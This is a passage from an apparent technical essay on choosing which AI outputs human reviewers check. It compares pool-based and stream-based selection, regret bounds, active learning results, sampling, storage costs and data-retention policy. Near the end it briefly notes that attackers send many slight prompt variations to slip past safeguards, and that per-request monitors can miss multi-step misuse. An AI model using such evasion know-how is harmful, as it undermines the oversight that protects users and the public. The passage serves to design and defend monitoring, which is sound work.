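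They proved that the regret of this rule stays below a fixed limit however many outputs and reviews there are, provided that the program knows how common each grade is. They also proved that plans fixed in advance, which they call non-adaptive, can't match this. If there are clearly more reviews than top-grade outputs, but too few to cover everything above the lowest grade, even the best such plan loses an amount that grows with the square root of *n*. (What adapts here is the threshold. The scores stay the same.)

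The fixed limit on the loss can still be high, because it depends on how rare the rarest grade is. Arlotto and Gurvich analyse an example, supplied by the computer scientist Robert Kleinberg, in which few outputs get the middle grade. If that grade becomes ten times rarer, the loss can grow tenfold, but it reaches that level only with a hundred times as many outputs.

Small budgets are an exception in the other direction, because deciding one output at a time can then lose almost nothing. Suppose a monitor grades 20% of 1,000 outputs high and reviewers can check only 5%. The program can accept every high output until the reviews run out, and it loses little because all the high outputs have the same grade. But the 50 reviews would be gone after about 250 outputs. The model includes no penalty for leaving the other 750 unchecked, and a real organisation probably should.

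### Gaps in the scores

The loss is larger when scores fall into separate clusters and the review budget matches the size of the top one. Suppose a monitor gives 5% of outputs a score between 0.8 and 1 and the rest a score between 0 and 0.2. With 50 reviews for 1,000 outputs, the pool's cutoff falls in the top cluster on days with more than 50 high scores and in the bottom cluster on days with fewer. Because the number of high scores isn't clear until late in the day, a program that decides one output at a time may use a review on a 0.2 at noon and have none left for a 0.9 in the evening.

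Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2022), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation*, proved that the updated threshold's loss here again grows with the square root of *n*. Whenever slightly more reviews remain than the expected number of high scores still to come, the threshold drops across the gap and low scores start to pass. In this example, the updated threshold would miss between one and two more of the day's high scores than the pool would. With 100,000 outputs and 5,000 reviews, the difference would be about ten times as large.

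Their remedy is to use the gap as the threshold whenever the usual formula comes close to it. The program then accepts only high scores for most of the day and uses any spare reviews at the end. This loses little, because the low scores available late in the day are about as good as those it rejected earlier. With a top cluster of only 5%, though, their algorithm follows this principle only while more than about 77,000 outputs are still to come. Its guarantee is therefore of little use to an organisation with 1,000 outputs a day, which can calculate the exact rule instead.

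Nobody knew whether a gap made the problem harder for the best possible rule or only for the shortcut. Earlier work had found rules whose loss grew no faster than (log *n*)², but the proven minimum was only log *n*. In July 2026, Zhang settled this for two evenly spread clusters with a budget that matches the top one, proving that every rule loses at least on the order of (log *n*)².

The loss is larger when scores thin out near the cutoff, because neighbouring scores there are further apart and choosing the wrong output loses more. Besbes and his co-authors measure the thinning by a number β, which is 0 if scores are as dense near the cutoff as elsewhere. When β is above 0, the unavoidable loss grows like *n* to the power β/(2(β + 1)). With β = 1, the density of scores falls steadily to zero at the cutoff and the loss grows like the fourth root of *n*, so a hundred times as many outputs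 means about three times the loss. As β increases, the growth approaches the square root of *n*. Zhang proved that when there is also a gap, an extra logarithmic factor is unavoidable for some budgets slightly larger than the top cluster.

A team with irregular scores doesn't have to work out which of these cases it is in. Besbes and colleagues also describe a method that simulates the rest of the day many times. For each simulation, the program calculates the best total it could reach with hindsight if it accepted the current output, and the best if it rejected it. It then makes the choice with the higher average. In their setting, this method matches the guarantee of the gap rule without locating the gaps. An organisation could draw its simulated days from last month's scores.

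### A team with no past scores

All of these rules require knowing how scores are distributed, which a team with a new product doesn't know yet. The weakest assumption under which theorists can still prove useful guarantees is that the outputs arrive in random order, whatever their scores are.

Kleinberg solved this version in 2005. *Online Auctions and Generalized Secretary Problems* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2008) describes the algorithm, which splits the stream into two halves and uses at most half of the *k* available reviews on the first. For the second half, it sets the threshold at the (*k*/2)th-best score from the first, which is the 25th-best score if there are 50 reviews. It then accepts every output that beats the threshold until the reviews run out. To choose outputs in the first half, it applies the same method to that half alone, splitting it in half again, and so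 on.

The share of the pool's total that this algorithm loses shrinks like 1/√*k*, and no algorithm can make it shrink faster. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the loss therefore grows like √*k*. *Additively Competitive Secretaries* (Mahdian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) confirms this with a full proof of the lower bound. The proof compares two kinds of day that differ only slightly in how many outputs score 1. Accepting outputs that score 1/2 is right on one kind of day and wrong on the other, but halfway through the day the program doesn't have enough data to tell which kind it is. The proof guarantees a loss of only √*k*/1600, so it establishes how the loss grows but not how large it is for 50 reviews.

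When only one output can be reviewed, the classic rule is to skip the first 37% of outputs and then pick the first one that beats them all. On average it secures at least 37% of the best score, and no rule can guarantee a larger share. But on a scale from 0 to 1, its average loss can reach 0.63, as when one output scores 1 and all the others score close to 0. Mahdian and colleagues show that a threshold that falls steadily from 1 at the start of the day to 0 at the end never loses more than 0.25 on average. If the program also skips any output that isn't the best so far, and the threshold is adjusted to suit, the worst average loss drops to 0.19. No rule can bring it below 0.152.

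A lack of past scores is temporary, however. After a week, the team in the running example has 7,000 scores, enough to tell fairly accurately whether a new output scores in the top 5%.

### Small budgets and large ones

If a team knows its score distribution, the case for a pool depends little on the size of the review budget. With evenly spread scores and 1,000 outputs, the updated threshold loses 0.13 with 50 reviews and 0.69 with 500, each less than 0.3% of the pool's total. The best rule for a single review loses about 0.1%. In absolute terms, the loss is greatest when half the outputs can be reviewed, and it is zero when none or all can be.

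Without past scores, a team can lose a larger share of the value when it has few reviews. A team with one review is guaranteed only 37% of the best value on average, while a team with thousands can expect to do almost as well as if it had chosen from the full pool. Going from 50 reviews to 5,000 cuts the share lost in the worst case by roughly a factor of ten, although the total amount lost grows by about the same factor. A team with very few reviews and no history therefore has the most to gain from waiting until it can compare outputs.

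### What the small losses depend on

The updated threshold depends on how many outputs are left, and a wrong forecast of that number can reduce the total far more than the lack of a pool does. Suppose the forecast is 1,000 outputs and only 800 arrive. The program will have used about 40 of its 50 reviews, for a total of 39.0, which is 9.4 less than the 48.4 a pool would have reached. If 1,200 arrive, the program will have used all its reviews by the thousandth output, for a total of 48.6, which is 0.3 less than the pool's 48.9. It is therefore safer to guess low, and to revise the forecast during the day.

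*Full information problem with random horizon* (Entwistle and Sofronov, 2025) studies streams that can end without warning. In one example, every output has the same chance of being the last. With one review and about ten outputs on average, the best rule falls 0.13 short of someone who knows both the scores and when the stream will end. When exactly ten outputs will arrive and that number is known in advance, the best rule falls only 0.05 short of the pool.

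The small losses also depend on scores arriving independently, so that a high score in the morning doesn't help predict the afternoon's scores. Suppose every output scoring above 0.5 arrives in the morning and every output scoring below 0.5 in the afternoon. The day's scores are as evenly spread as before, and a pool still collects 48.7. The updated threshold collects only about 41, because it saves a quarter of its reviews for high scores that never come. In the opposite order, it collects about 48.3. Babaioff and his co-authors note that if scores can take any size and arrive in the worst possible order, a rule with one review can't guarantee more than a fraction on the order of 1/*n* of the best value. AI outputs can arrive in clumps because of drift or sudden bursts of similar requests.

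Two simplifications also limit the results. All reviews take equally long, and no verdict changes the score of a later output.

Every figure here measures value by the scores. If the scores are wrong, a pool suffers as much as a stream, and an organisation could collect 48.7 points a day without catching many errors that matter. Improving the scores would probably help more than switching to a pool. In Park and colleagues' test, ranking by review value instead of risk more than doubled the number of repairable errors that reached a reviewer. In the 1,000-output example, switching from an updated threshold to a pool adds 0.3% to the total.

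## How much is lost when each review changes what should be reviewed next?

Deciding on outputs one at a time loses little when their scores are fixed. Under adaptive selection, each verdict can change the scores, so an output the program passed over in the morning may be the most useful one to review by the afternoon. Unlike a pool-based program, a stream-based program can't go back to it.

Suppose a shop changed its returns policy last week, and 40 of the day's 1,000 outputs still quote the old policy. The monitor's training data is older than the change, so nearly all 40 get low scores. One scores high for an unrelated reason, a reviewer marks it wrong, and after retraining the other 39 score 0.90. With a pool, the reviewer sees that output in the first round of ten reviews, and the remaining 40 reviews are enough to check all 39. In a stream, the reviewer can't see it until it arrives.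 If it arrives at midday, about 20 of the wrong answers have already gone past, and the program can no longer send them to a reviewer.

The stream therefore misses about 20 faults in a day, whereas the updated threshold lost only 0.13 points a day with fixed scores. The example is extreme because a single verdict changes 39 scores. The loss is small again if verdicts hardly change the scores, and it matters less if the team only wants to teach the monitor.

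### Copying a pool exactly

In the 2018 journal version of their paper, Sabato and Hess measure the disadvantage of a stream by how many outputs a stream algorithm must see to copy a pool algorithm that selects *q* of *m* outputs. Copying means that the selected outputs and their verdicts have exactly the same probability distribution under both algorithms.

One simple way to simulate a pool algorithm on a stream is to record the first *m* outputs, work out which one the algorithm would pick, and wait for an identical output to arrive. This is very slow if outputs rarely repeat, and a long answer to a customer may never repeat. Another way is to review all of the first *m* outputs, which is what a review budget is meant to avoid, and keep only the verdicts the algorithm would have collected.

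Their general algorithm works for any pool algorithm and uses exactly *q* reviews. After each review, it builds a new imaginary pool from the outputs already reviewed and a batch of fresh arrivals. It then checks whether the pool algorithm, run on this pool, would have made the same earlier selections and would now pick the output that has just arrived. If so, the stream algorithm reviews that output. If not, it discards the fresh arrivals and draws more. The expected number of outputs is at most

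*m*² × (*em* / (*q* − 1))^(*q* − 1)

where *e* ≈ 2.718. For *m* = 1,000 and *q* = 50, this comes to about 3 × 10⁹¹, so the algorithm is of no practical use.

Sabato and Hess also proved that exponential growth in *q* is unavoidable for some pool algorithms. Their proof uses a pool in which one item is an instruction sheet and the others are numbers between 0 and 1. The sheet lists the ranks of *q* − 1 numbers, such as the 3rd, 17th and 40th smallest. The pool algorithm looks at the sheet and reviews those numbers. If every verdict is 0, it uses its last review on the sheet itself. Otherwise, it reviews the smallest number.

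A stream algorithm can't review a sheet early, because whether the sheet belongs in the selection depends on verdicts it doesn't have yet. It has to review *q* − 1 numbers first and then wait for a sheet that could have listed them. Very few sheets fit, and their share shrinks exponentially as *q* grows. The pool algorithm avoids this wait because it starts from the sheet.

This result has little bearing on an organisation with 1,000 outputs a day, and few teams would choose outputs this way anyway. The proof applies only when *m* is at least 16*q*² log(4*q*) + 1, which is about 212,000 outputs for 50 reviews, and only when *q* exceeds a minimum that the paper doesn't specify.

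### Taking the highest score each round

Most selection rules in active learning, such as uncertainty sampling with retraining after every label, simply pick the remaining item with the highest current score. For these rules, the stream needs to grow only in proportion to *q*.

To copy such a rule, Sabato and Hess repeatedly apply the secretary rule, which skips the first 37% of outputs. For the first review, the algorithm runs the secretary rule on the next 1,000 outputs. After all 1,000 arrive, it checks whether the output it reviewed had the highest score. If so, it keeps the verdict and moves on to the next review with new scores. Otherwise, it discards the verdict and starts again with fresh outputs. It also ignores any output that would have beaten an earlier selection, because no pool could have contained both.

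An attempt succeeds with probability 1/*e*, so each counted review takes about 2.72 attempts. Some attempts end without a review because the best output was among the first 37%. On average, the algorithm uses *e* − 1 ≈ 1.72 reviews for each one that counts. For *m* = 1,000 and *q* = 50, that makes about 86 reviews and 136,000 outputs. The paper's text gives the number of reviews as *eq*, which would be 136, but its own formula gives 86. At 1,000 outputs a day, copying one evening's selection would take about 136 days.

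The algorithm can use fewer reviews if it waits longer in each attempt. The table gives the expected numbers, calculated from the paper's formulas, for copying 50 selections from a pool of 1,000.

| Stream rule | Reviews | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Let 37% pass in each attempt | 86 | 136,000 |
| Let 80% pass in each attempt | 56 | 280,000 |
| Review only the last output, and only if it is the best | 50 | 50,000,000 |
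| Know all future outputs, but take them in order | 50 | 50,000 |

The last row comes from a setting that Sabato and Hess call a precognitive stream, where the algorithm knows every future output but still has to select outputs as they arrive. No organisation has this knowledge, but the setting separates the effect of not knowing the future from the effect of being unable to go back. With fixed scores, a precognitive algorithm would need only the original 1,000 outputs, because it could pick out the top 50 as they arrived. When scores change after every review, it needs up to 50,000, because the next-best output may already have passed. Not knowing the future then multiplies that number by only about 2.7, so in this worst case most of the increase comes from being unable to go back.

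These figures are upper bounds. Sabato and Hess also proved that for some scoring rules the required stream length grows almost in proportion to *q* times *m*, even with full knowledge of the future. But the constants in the proof are small, so for 50 reviews and a pool of 1,000 it shows only that the stream needs at least 147 outputs, fewer than the pool has. The true requirement for the least favourable rule could be anywhere between 147 and 136,000.

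### The gap for yes-or-no classifiers

The scoring rules in these proofs are artificial, so Sabato and Hess also study ordinary active learning, where the aim is to learn a yes-or-no classifier. They assume that verdicts are error-free and that one of a finite list of candidate classifiers is perfect.

In one known case, a stream needs far more unlabelled items than a pool because each label reveals which item to ask about next. A pool learner can go straight to that item, but a stream learner has to wait for it to arrive. Knowing when items will arrive doesn't help, because they rarely arrive in the order the learner needs them. The gap is widest when *q* is close to the square root of *m*, where the stream needs roughly *m* to the power 1.5 items, ignoring logarithmic factors.

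This result is also about growth. With the constants in the proof, the guaranteed stream length exceeds the pool size only once *q* passes about 40,000, and *m* must then be over 100 billion.

They also proved that the gap can't be very large if the pool learner can tell when it has succeeded. A stream learner can then get within twice the pool learner's error margin. It needs at most *q* labels and *m* times *q* items, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers.

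They add that the difference "can be seen as negligible" when few labels are needed. In their example, learning from random labels to an error rate of ε takes about 1/ε items. A good pool learner needs only about log(1/ε) labels, and a stream learner needs about log(1/ε)/ε items to find that many. At an error rate of 1%, the stream learner needs about five times as many items as random labelling does. That is negligible if unlabelled items are free and arrive by the million, but a team that gets 1,000 outputs a day might notice if it had to wait five days instead of one.

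### Doing as well without making the same choices

Exact copying is a much stricter test than equal performance. A team doesn't need its stream rule to pick the same outputs that a pool would have picked, only outputs that are about as useful. The copying algorithm also throws away a verdict about 36 times in the example because the reviewed output turned out to be second best, and a sensible team would keep those verdicts.

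Fujii and Kashima (2016), in *Budgeted stream-based active learning via adaptive submodular maximization*, compare performance directly. Their method divides the stream into one segment per review and selects one output from each. With 1,000 outputs and 50 reviews, each segment has 20 outputs. In one version, the program keeps the best output so far and sends it to a reviewer at the end of the segment. In the other, it must decide on each output as it arrives, so it applies the secretary rule within each segment, skipping the first seven outputs.

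The version that can hold one output is guaranteed, on average, at least 16% of the value that the best possible pool policy would collect, and the version that decides immediately is guaranteed at least 8%. Always taking the highest-scoring output from a pool is guaranteed 63% under similar conditions. The two streaming guarantees require that outputs arrive in random order, that their number is known, and that returns diminish, meaning that having more verdicts never makes a further plan of reviews more valuable.

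A guarantee of 8% is too low to justify giving up a pool, but the guarantees are for the worst case, and the methods did much better in experiments. Fujii and Kashima tested them on 569 cell samples from breast cancer diagnosis and on 14,780 images of handwritten zeros and ones, with 30, 40 or 50 labels and 100 random orderings. Both stream versions had lower error rates than random selection. The version that could hold one output was competitive with the pool method it was based on.

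These were easy tasks with two classes, but the result suggests that a short wait may recover much of the benefit of a pool. If the organisation's 1,000 outputs arrive evenly around the clock, 20 arrive in about half an hour.

### Why pool methods choose in batches

In theory, a pool learner rescores the whole pool after each label. With neural networks this usually takes too much computation, because each label requires another round of training. Saran, Yousefi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Streaming Active Learning with Deep Neural Networks* that continuing from the previous weights tends to make the network worse at handling new data, so practitioners usually retrain from scratch. They therefore label a whole batch before retraining, which is the standard procedure in recent work such as *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026).

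Selecting outputs in batches can waste reviews on similar items. Suppose the ten outputs with the highest uncertainty all quote the old returns policy. The first verdict would probably settle how the monitor should treat the other nine, but the program has already committed to reviewing all ten. Selecting one at a time avoids this because the other nine uncertainty scores would fall after the first verdict. Batch selection needs a separate rule to keep the items different from one another.

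Xia and colleagues sort the common methods into uncertainty methods, diversity methods, and hybrids of the two. K-center selection, a diversity method, represents each item as a point and repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already picked. BADGE, a hybrid that many papers use as a benchmark, represents each item by its gradient, which describes how the last layer of the network would change if the network's best guess were the correct label. The gradient is longer when the guess is less certain, and items that would teach the network the same thing have gradients pointing the same way. BADGE picks a batch of items whose gradients lie far apart, which favours items that are both uncertain and different from one another.

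Finding the best possible batch is infeasible because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose even ten outputs from 1,000. As *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) explains, greedy shortcuts or random subsampling are therefore standard. Even a pool-based program with access to every output only approximates the best batch.

How varied the reviewed outputs should be depends on what the reviews are for. If a team is training a monitor, reviewing ten near-identical outputs wastes most of the reviews. But if the team is repairing mistakes and ten customers were told the wrong returns policy, all ten need a correction. One review may be enough to send all ten corrections, but the team shouldn't drop the other nine outputs from its list just because they are similar.

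Batches also narrow the difference between pools and streams. Verdicts don't change the scores within a batch, so if diversity is ignored, using a stream causes only the small losses found with fixed scores. A team that retrains after every ten reviews changes its scores only four times during a day of 50 reviews, compared with 49 times if it retrains after each review. With a stream, the team still can't go back to earlier outputs after each change.

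### Pools and streams with neural networks

Saran and colleagues built a stream-based counterpart to BADGE, called VeSSAL, which looks at each item once and decides immediately whether to request a label. It computes the item's gradient and a measure of novelty, which is high when the gradient is long and points in a direction that the items selected so far don't cover. The chance of selection is

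target rate × (novelty of this item) / (average novelty of all items so far)

up to a maximum of 1. With a target rate of 5%, an item three times as novel as the average has a 15% chance of selection. In the experiments, the target rate was the number of labels left divided by the number of items left. This is the same correction that makes the updated threshold work so well with fixed scores.

The VeSSAL paper compares its method with pool methods and with random selection on three public image collections and one real stream. The stream came from people who wore augmented-reality headsets at home and named the objects they handled, and it had about 11,000 training images in 43 classes. Most batches contained between 100 and 10,000 items, but some for the headset data had as few as ten. The experiments used two kinds of neural network, and each experiment was run three times.

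With items in random order, only BADGE did better than VeSSAL overall, though VeSSAL beat it in a few experiments. The two needed about the same number of labels to reach a given accuracy, and both needed fewer than random selection. The researchers then put the items in a difficult order to imitate drift. They sorted two of the image collections by the main way their images varied and left the headset images in the order people had recorded them. VeSSAL then needed slightly more labels than BADGE. It was faster for large batches, though, because its selection time hardly depends on batch size.

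However, this test leaves out the main disadvantage of a stream, which is that an item passed over may be gone for good, as with the morning's wrong answers about the returns policy. Any item that VeSSAL passed over in one batch became available again for the next, after the network had been retrained. The researchers did this so that they could compare VeSSAL with pool methods. The experiment therefore shows only that little is lost by committing to decisions *within* a batch.

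*Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026), a study of the seals that guide car windows, uses a stream in which items don't return. In each of 100 rounds, 3,000 unlabelled designs arrive. The program labels the 750 about which the network is most uncertain and another 250 at random, then permanently discards the rest. Each round is a small pool inside a stream, much like an organisation that ranks its outputs every evening and never returns to them. But the program labels a third of everything that arrives, so a useful item is far more likely to be selected than it would be if reviewers could check only 5%.

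Starting with better scores can help avoid discarding useful items in the first rounds. Xia and colleagues describe methods that have a language model label a starting set before any person does, so that selection doesn't begin with an untrained model. This should help a stream more than a pool.

### Calling an expert or guessing

All these experiments measure the model's accuracy after training. They don't count the mistakes it would have made during training, which matter a great deal if customers are already receiving its answers.

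Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, count both expert calls and wrong guesses. In their setting, a system answers questions one at a time, as in customer support, and starts with no knowledge. For each question, it can guess or call an expert who is always right. Calling the expert reduces the system's reward, and a wrong guess reduces it by at least as much. The system gets no feedback on its guesses. Regret is the gap between its total reward and that of a system that already knows every correct answer.

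The most cautious of their algorithms represents each question as a point, with similar questions close together. It assumes that if two questions have the same correct answer, so does every question that lies between them. For each answer, the algorithm draws the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the questions for which the expert gave that answer. If a new question falls inside one of these regions, the algorithm gives that region's answer. Otherwise, it calls the expert. As long as the assumption holds, it never gives a wrong answer.

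With points on a line, the regret of this algorithm grows as the logarithm of the number of questions, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. In *d* dimensions, the bound is that logarithm raised to the power *d*. This is a serious limitation because the regions form only when the number of questions is at least exponential in *d*. For 20 dimensions, *e*^*d* is about 485 million, and representations of text usually have hundreds of dimensions.

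For shorter streams, Réveillard and colleagues propose calling the expert until the system has a good estimate of the centre of each answer's cluster of questions, and then guessing the answer with the nearest centre. If the clusters are far enough apart, the regret grows like *N* log *N*, where *N* is the number of possible answers. They also describe a version of the cautious algorithm with an adjustable threshold that allows more guessing. In their tests on artificial data and real questions, this version had lower regret than the nearest-centre method and the earlier methods they compared.

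As in this setting, human review of AI outputs usually provides no feedback on an output that nobody reviews. This creates a weakness that the theory leaves out because it assumes correct answers never change. If the shop changes its returns policy, the cautious algorithm will keep giving the old answer to every question inside the old region without ever asking the expert about any of them. A pool would let the team revisit those answers once it learned of the change, but the ranking alone wouldn't reveal the change if all of them had low scores.

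The theory also holds only if questions arrive independently from an unchanging source. Réveillard and colleagues show that if an adversary chooses the questions, any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of questions. The adversary can keep asking about cases close to the boundary between two answers, so the system must either pay the expert almost every time or risk a mistake.

### When choosing hardly beats random selection

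A reasonable stream rule should usually do at least as well as random selection and no better than a good pool method, so if the pool method barely beats random selection, the difference between pool and stream must be small too.

This seems to be the case for some of the labels that developers use to train language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of its own answers after a judge has marked the better one. The study compared randomly chosen pairs with actively selected ones. The active method kept the prompts in a batch that the model was most uncertain about, then took the pairs of answers that the model rated furthest apart. All the judges were AI models.

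Oh and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, active selection showed no significant advantage over random selection. With a strong open judge, the trained model won 50–60% of comparisons under either method, and with GPT-5-mini as the judge, active selection did worse than random. Results were similar for a larger model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that the model's fresh answers are varied and relevant enough for training on a random sample to work well.

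Active selection did help one model that was prone to collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless, random selection lowered its accuracy on standard tests by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some training runs went badly wrong. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. Differences were much smaller for the more robust models.

The study also found that each cycle of choosing and training took about 20 times as long with active selection. That is a strong argument against active selection when an AI judge supplies the labels cheaply, but a much weaker one when a person spends 30 minutes on each review, because the extra computing time then matters little by comparison. The study tested only one active method, which had no rule for keeping the selected items diverse, and it included no model above 7 billion parameters.

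*ActiveDPO* (2025) similarly reports that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models, and predicts the same when labels are very noisy. Both conditions could apply to an organisation that uses human verdicts to train a large monitor, especially if its reviewers often disagree.

Random selection, however, does poorly at finding rare faults, as it did with Lewis and Gale's rarest news categories. The choice between pool and stream can matter here if the score is good at finding what the team is looking for. In Park and colleagues' test, ranking by risk beat random selection by only about three percentage points on errors left exposed after repair, so a team using that ranking would have lost at most that much by switching to a stream that did no worse than random.

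## Does pool-based selection need the whole dataset in memory?

If scores are fixed and review can wait until the evening, a program doing pool-based selection only has to hold as many outputs as people can review. The textbook objection that it has to hold every candidate at once doesn't apply in that case.

Suppose five outputs arrive and the reviewer has time for two. The program keeps a list of the two highest-scoring outputs so far. If a new output scores higher than the lower-scoring one on the list, the program replaces that one with the new output.

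| Arrival | Score | What the program does | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.31 | Adds it, because the list has room | 0.31 |
| 2nd | 0.74 | Adds it, because the list has room | 0.74, 0.31 |
| 3rd | 0.52 | Replaces 0.31 | 0.74, 0.52 |
| 4th | 0.90 | Replaces 0.52 | 0.90, 0.74 |
| 5th | 0.60 | Drops it, because 0.74 is higher | 0.90, 0.74 |

Selecting from the full pool would have given the same two outputs. The method always works because the program drops an output only when two others score at least as high, and only higher-scoring outputs can replace those two. A dropped output therefore can't belong in the final top two, except in a tie, where either choice is equally good.

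With 50 reviews for 1,000 outputs, the list has 50 entries. If the outputs arrive in random order, only about 200 get onto the list at any point, and with a million outputs only about 545 do. When outputs come from several servers, each server can keep its own top 50, and a program can pick the overall top 50 from the combined lists in the evening.

If the budget is in minutes, the program orders the list by value per minute and drops the last output whenever the ones above it already fill the available time. This selects the same outputs as working down a full ranking until one doesn't fit. The program may drop a short output that would have filled the last few minutes, but that hardly matters with a large budget.

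Stream-based selection can require storing more numbers than this list does, because its updated threshold relies on past scores, and a month of scores is 30,000 numbers. The list doesn't depend on past scores or a forecast of how many outputs will arrive, so it uses all 50 reviews even if only 800 outputs arrive instead of 1,000.

The list does require delaying review, so that the program can replace an output before anyone has spent time reviewing it. If the program in the five-output example had to decide immediately and used a threshold of 0.50, the reviewer would have checked the outputs scoring 0.74 and 0.52 and had no time left for the one scoring 0.90, even if the program had more memory.

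### Keeping a random sample

A fixed-size list can also hold a random sample, which is useful for estimating an error rate. Reservoir sampling maintains such a sample even if nobody knows how many outputs will arrive.

To keep a sample of 50, the program stores the first 50 outputs. It then keeps each later output, number *i*, with probability 50/*i*, so the 51st has a 50/51 chance of being kept. Each later output it keeps replaces a randomly chosen one in the sample.

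Every output then has the same chance of being in the sample. The 51st output enters with probability 50/51. Each stored output has a 50/51 × 1/50 = 1/51 chance of being replaced, so it also stays with probability 50/51. The same argument works at every later step. After 1,000 outputs, each has a 5% chance of being in the sample, and after 2,000, a 2.5% chance.

Sending each output to a reviewer with a fixed 5% chance is simpler, and reviewers can start immediately. But if 2,000 outputs arrive instead of 1,000, this method selects about 100 when the team has time to review 50. A 50-item reservoir selects exactly 50 in either case, but the selection isn't final until the last output arrives.

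Another way to get the same kind of sample is to give every output a random number between 0 and 1 and keep the 50 highest. This version extends easily to weighted sampling, in which some outputs have a better chance than others. If an output has weight *w* and random number *u*, the program ranks it by

*u*^(1/*w*)

A random number of 0.5 stays at 0.5 with a weight of 1 and rises to 0.79 with a weight of 3. A team could use the scores as weights so that reviewers see more of the suspicious outputs without ignoring the rest.

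When the sample contains more than one output, an output's chance of selection isn't proportional to its weight. Suppose three outputs have weights 3, 1 and 1, and the program keeps two. The first output has a 90% chance of selection and each of the others has a 55% chance, a ratio of about 1.6 rather than 3. Anyone who uses the sample for estimation needs the selection probabilities instead of the weights.

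### When the program has to keep more

A short list is no longer enough under adaptive selection. In the example of the changed returns policy, most of the 39 wrong answers would have ranked below the top 50 until a reviewer found the first one, and by then the program would have dropped them. A longer list of, say, 500 outputs helps if verdicts change the scores only a little, but it would not reliably have kept answers that started near the bottom.

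Rules that favour variety are also hard to apply with a short list, since the value of one output depends on the others. Suppose each output is a point on a line and the reviewer has time for three. If outputs have arrived at 0, 5, 6 and 10, K-center selection starting from 0 picks 10 next and then 5, which is farther from its nearest pick than 6 is. If another output then arrives at 14, the same rule applied to all five outputs picks 0, 14 and 6. A program that had kept only its three earlier picks would have discarded 6 and would have to pick 5 instead.

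The loss in this example is small, and approximate methods may be good enough. One such method, VeSSAL, doesn't need to store the outputs it rejects.

### The cost of storage and the cost of scoring

Even when a program does have to keep everything, the storage is usually cheap. Many selection rules work with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent texts, with similar texts getting similar numbers. If each embedding has 1,024 numbers and each number takes four bytes, a million outputs need

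1,000,000 × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 4.1 GB

An ordinary laptop can hold the embeddings of a million outputs in memory, which take up about 4 GB. An organisation with 1,000 outputs a day would need nearly three years to accumulate that many, and one day's embeddings take up only 4 MB. The texts themselves can stay on disk until a reviewer opens them.

Storage becomes a problem if the program also saves the similarity between every pair of outputs. A million outputs form about 500 billion pairs, which would take 2 TB at four bytes each. Programs can avoid this by calculating similarities as needed.

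Running a language model over every output probably costs much more than storing the embeddings. If each output has 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads) and the model costs $1 per million tokens, scoring a million outputs costs $2,000. Pool-based and stream-based selection both incur this cost once, because a program needs an output's score before it can compare the output with a threshold or a list.

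With an adaptive pool, the organisation may pay to score the same output repeatedly. If it rescores the remaining outputs after every ten reviews, the model reads 1,000 outputs in the first round, 990 in the second and 4,900 over all five rounds. If it rescores after every review, the model reads 48,775 over 50 rounds. At the same price, the daily cost is $2 with one scoring, about $10 with five rounds and about $98 with 50. An adaptive stream still costs $2, because the model scores each output only once, when it arrives.

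For this organisation, even $98 for scoring is less than the reviewers' pay, which is $500 for 50 reviews of 30 minutes each at $20 an hour. With a million outputs a day and the same 50 reviews, scoring everything once would cost $2,000, four times the reviewers' pay, and five rounds would cost about $10,000.

Stored embeddings can remove most of this extra cost. The language model embeds each output once, and after each batch of reviews the team retrains only a small classifier that uses the embeddings. Rescoring a million outputs with a simple classifier takes about a billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in roughly a second. Storing these embeddings takes 4 GB and saves thousands of dollars of computation. However, the classifier can only learn distinctions that the embeddings capture.

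### Customers who allow no retention

Privacy promises can restrict storage far more than memory prices do. Some customers of AI companies insist on zero data retention, which means the company analyses prompts and responses and then discards them (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) describes the two companies as competing over such policies.

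If an AI company has strictly promised not to store customers' data, it can't keep even a list of 50 outputs until the evening. It has to score each output as it arrives and then delete it. Any human review is difficult under such a promise, because a flagged output has to be stored until a person can read it.

Anthropic decided that this was too restrictive for its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, from 9 June 2026 it kept prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, even for customers that previously had zero retention. Its reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Each variation might score low, so a program that scores requests separately could miss the attack.

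This is a good argument for keeping some record of earlier requests, but a weaker one for keeping all the text. A running count of near-identical prompts from each customer might catch the simplest attacks. It probably wouldn't catch an espionage campaign whose steps look unrelated, which is another of Anthropic's examples.

The 30-day limit also sets a maximum age for the pool. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after that, unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it. A team that discovers a new kind of misuse can therefore search only the past month for it. Only a small group of approved reviewers may read a conversation, and only if it has been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer has asked in writing.

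Anthropic later offered enterprise customers an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Customers still have to store the data that Anthropic's systems monitor, but The Stack reports that they can do so in their own cloud accounts and under their own retention policies. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic announced its own. The June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers to the Mythos-class models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

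This arrangement keeps a pool but changes who reviews it. When the system flags something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, so the customer must provide the reviewers. The review budget is therefore also split between customers. A company with two alerts and three idle reviewers can't help one with 200 alerts and a single reviewer.

### Laws that require logs

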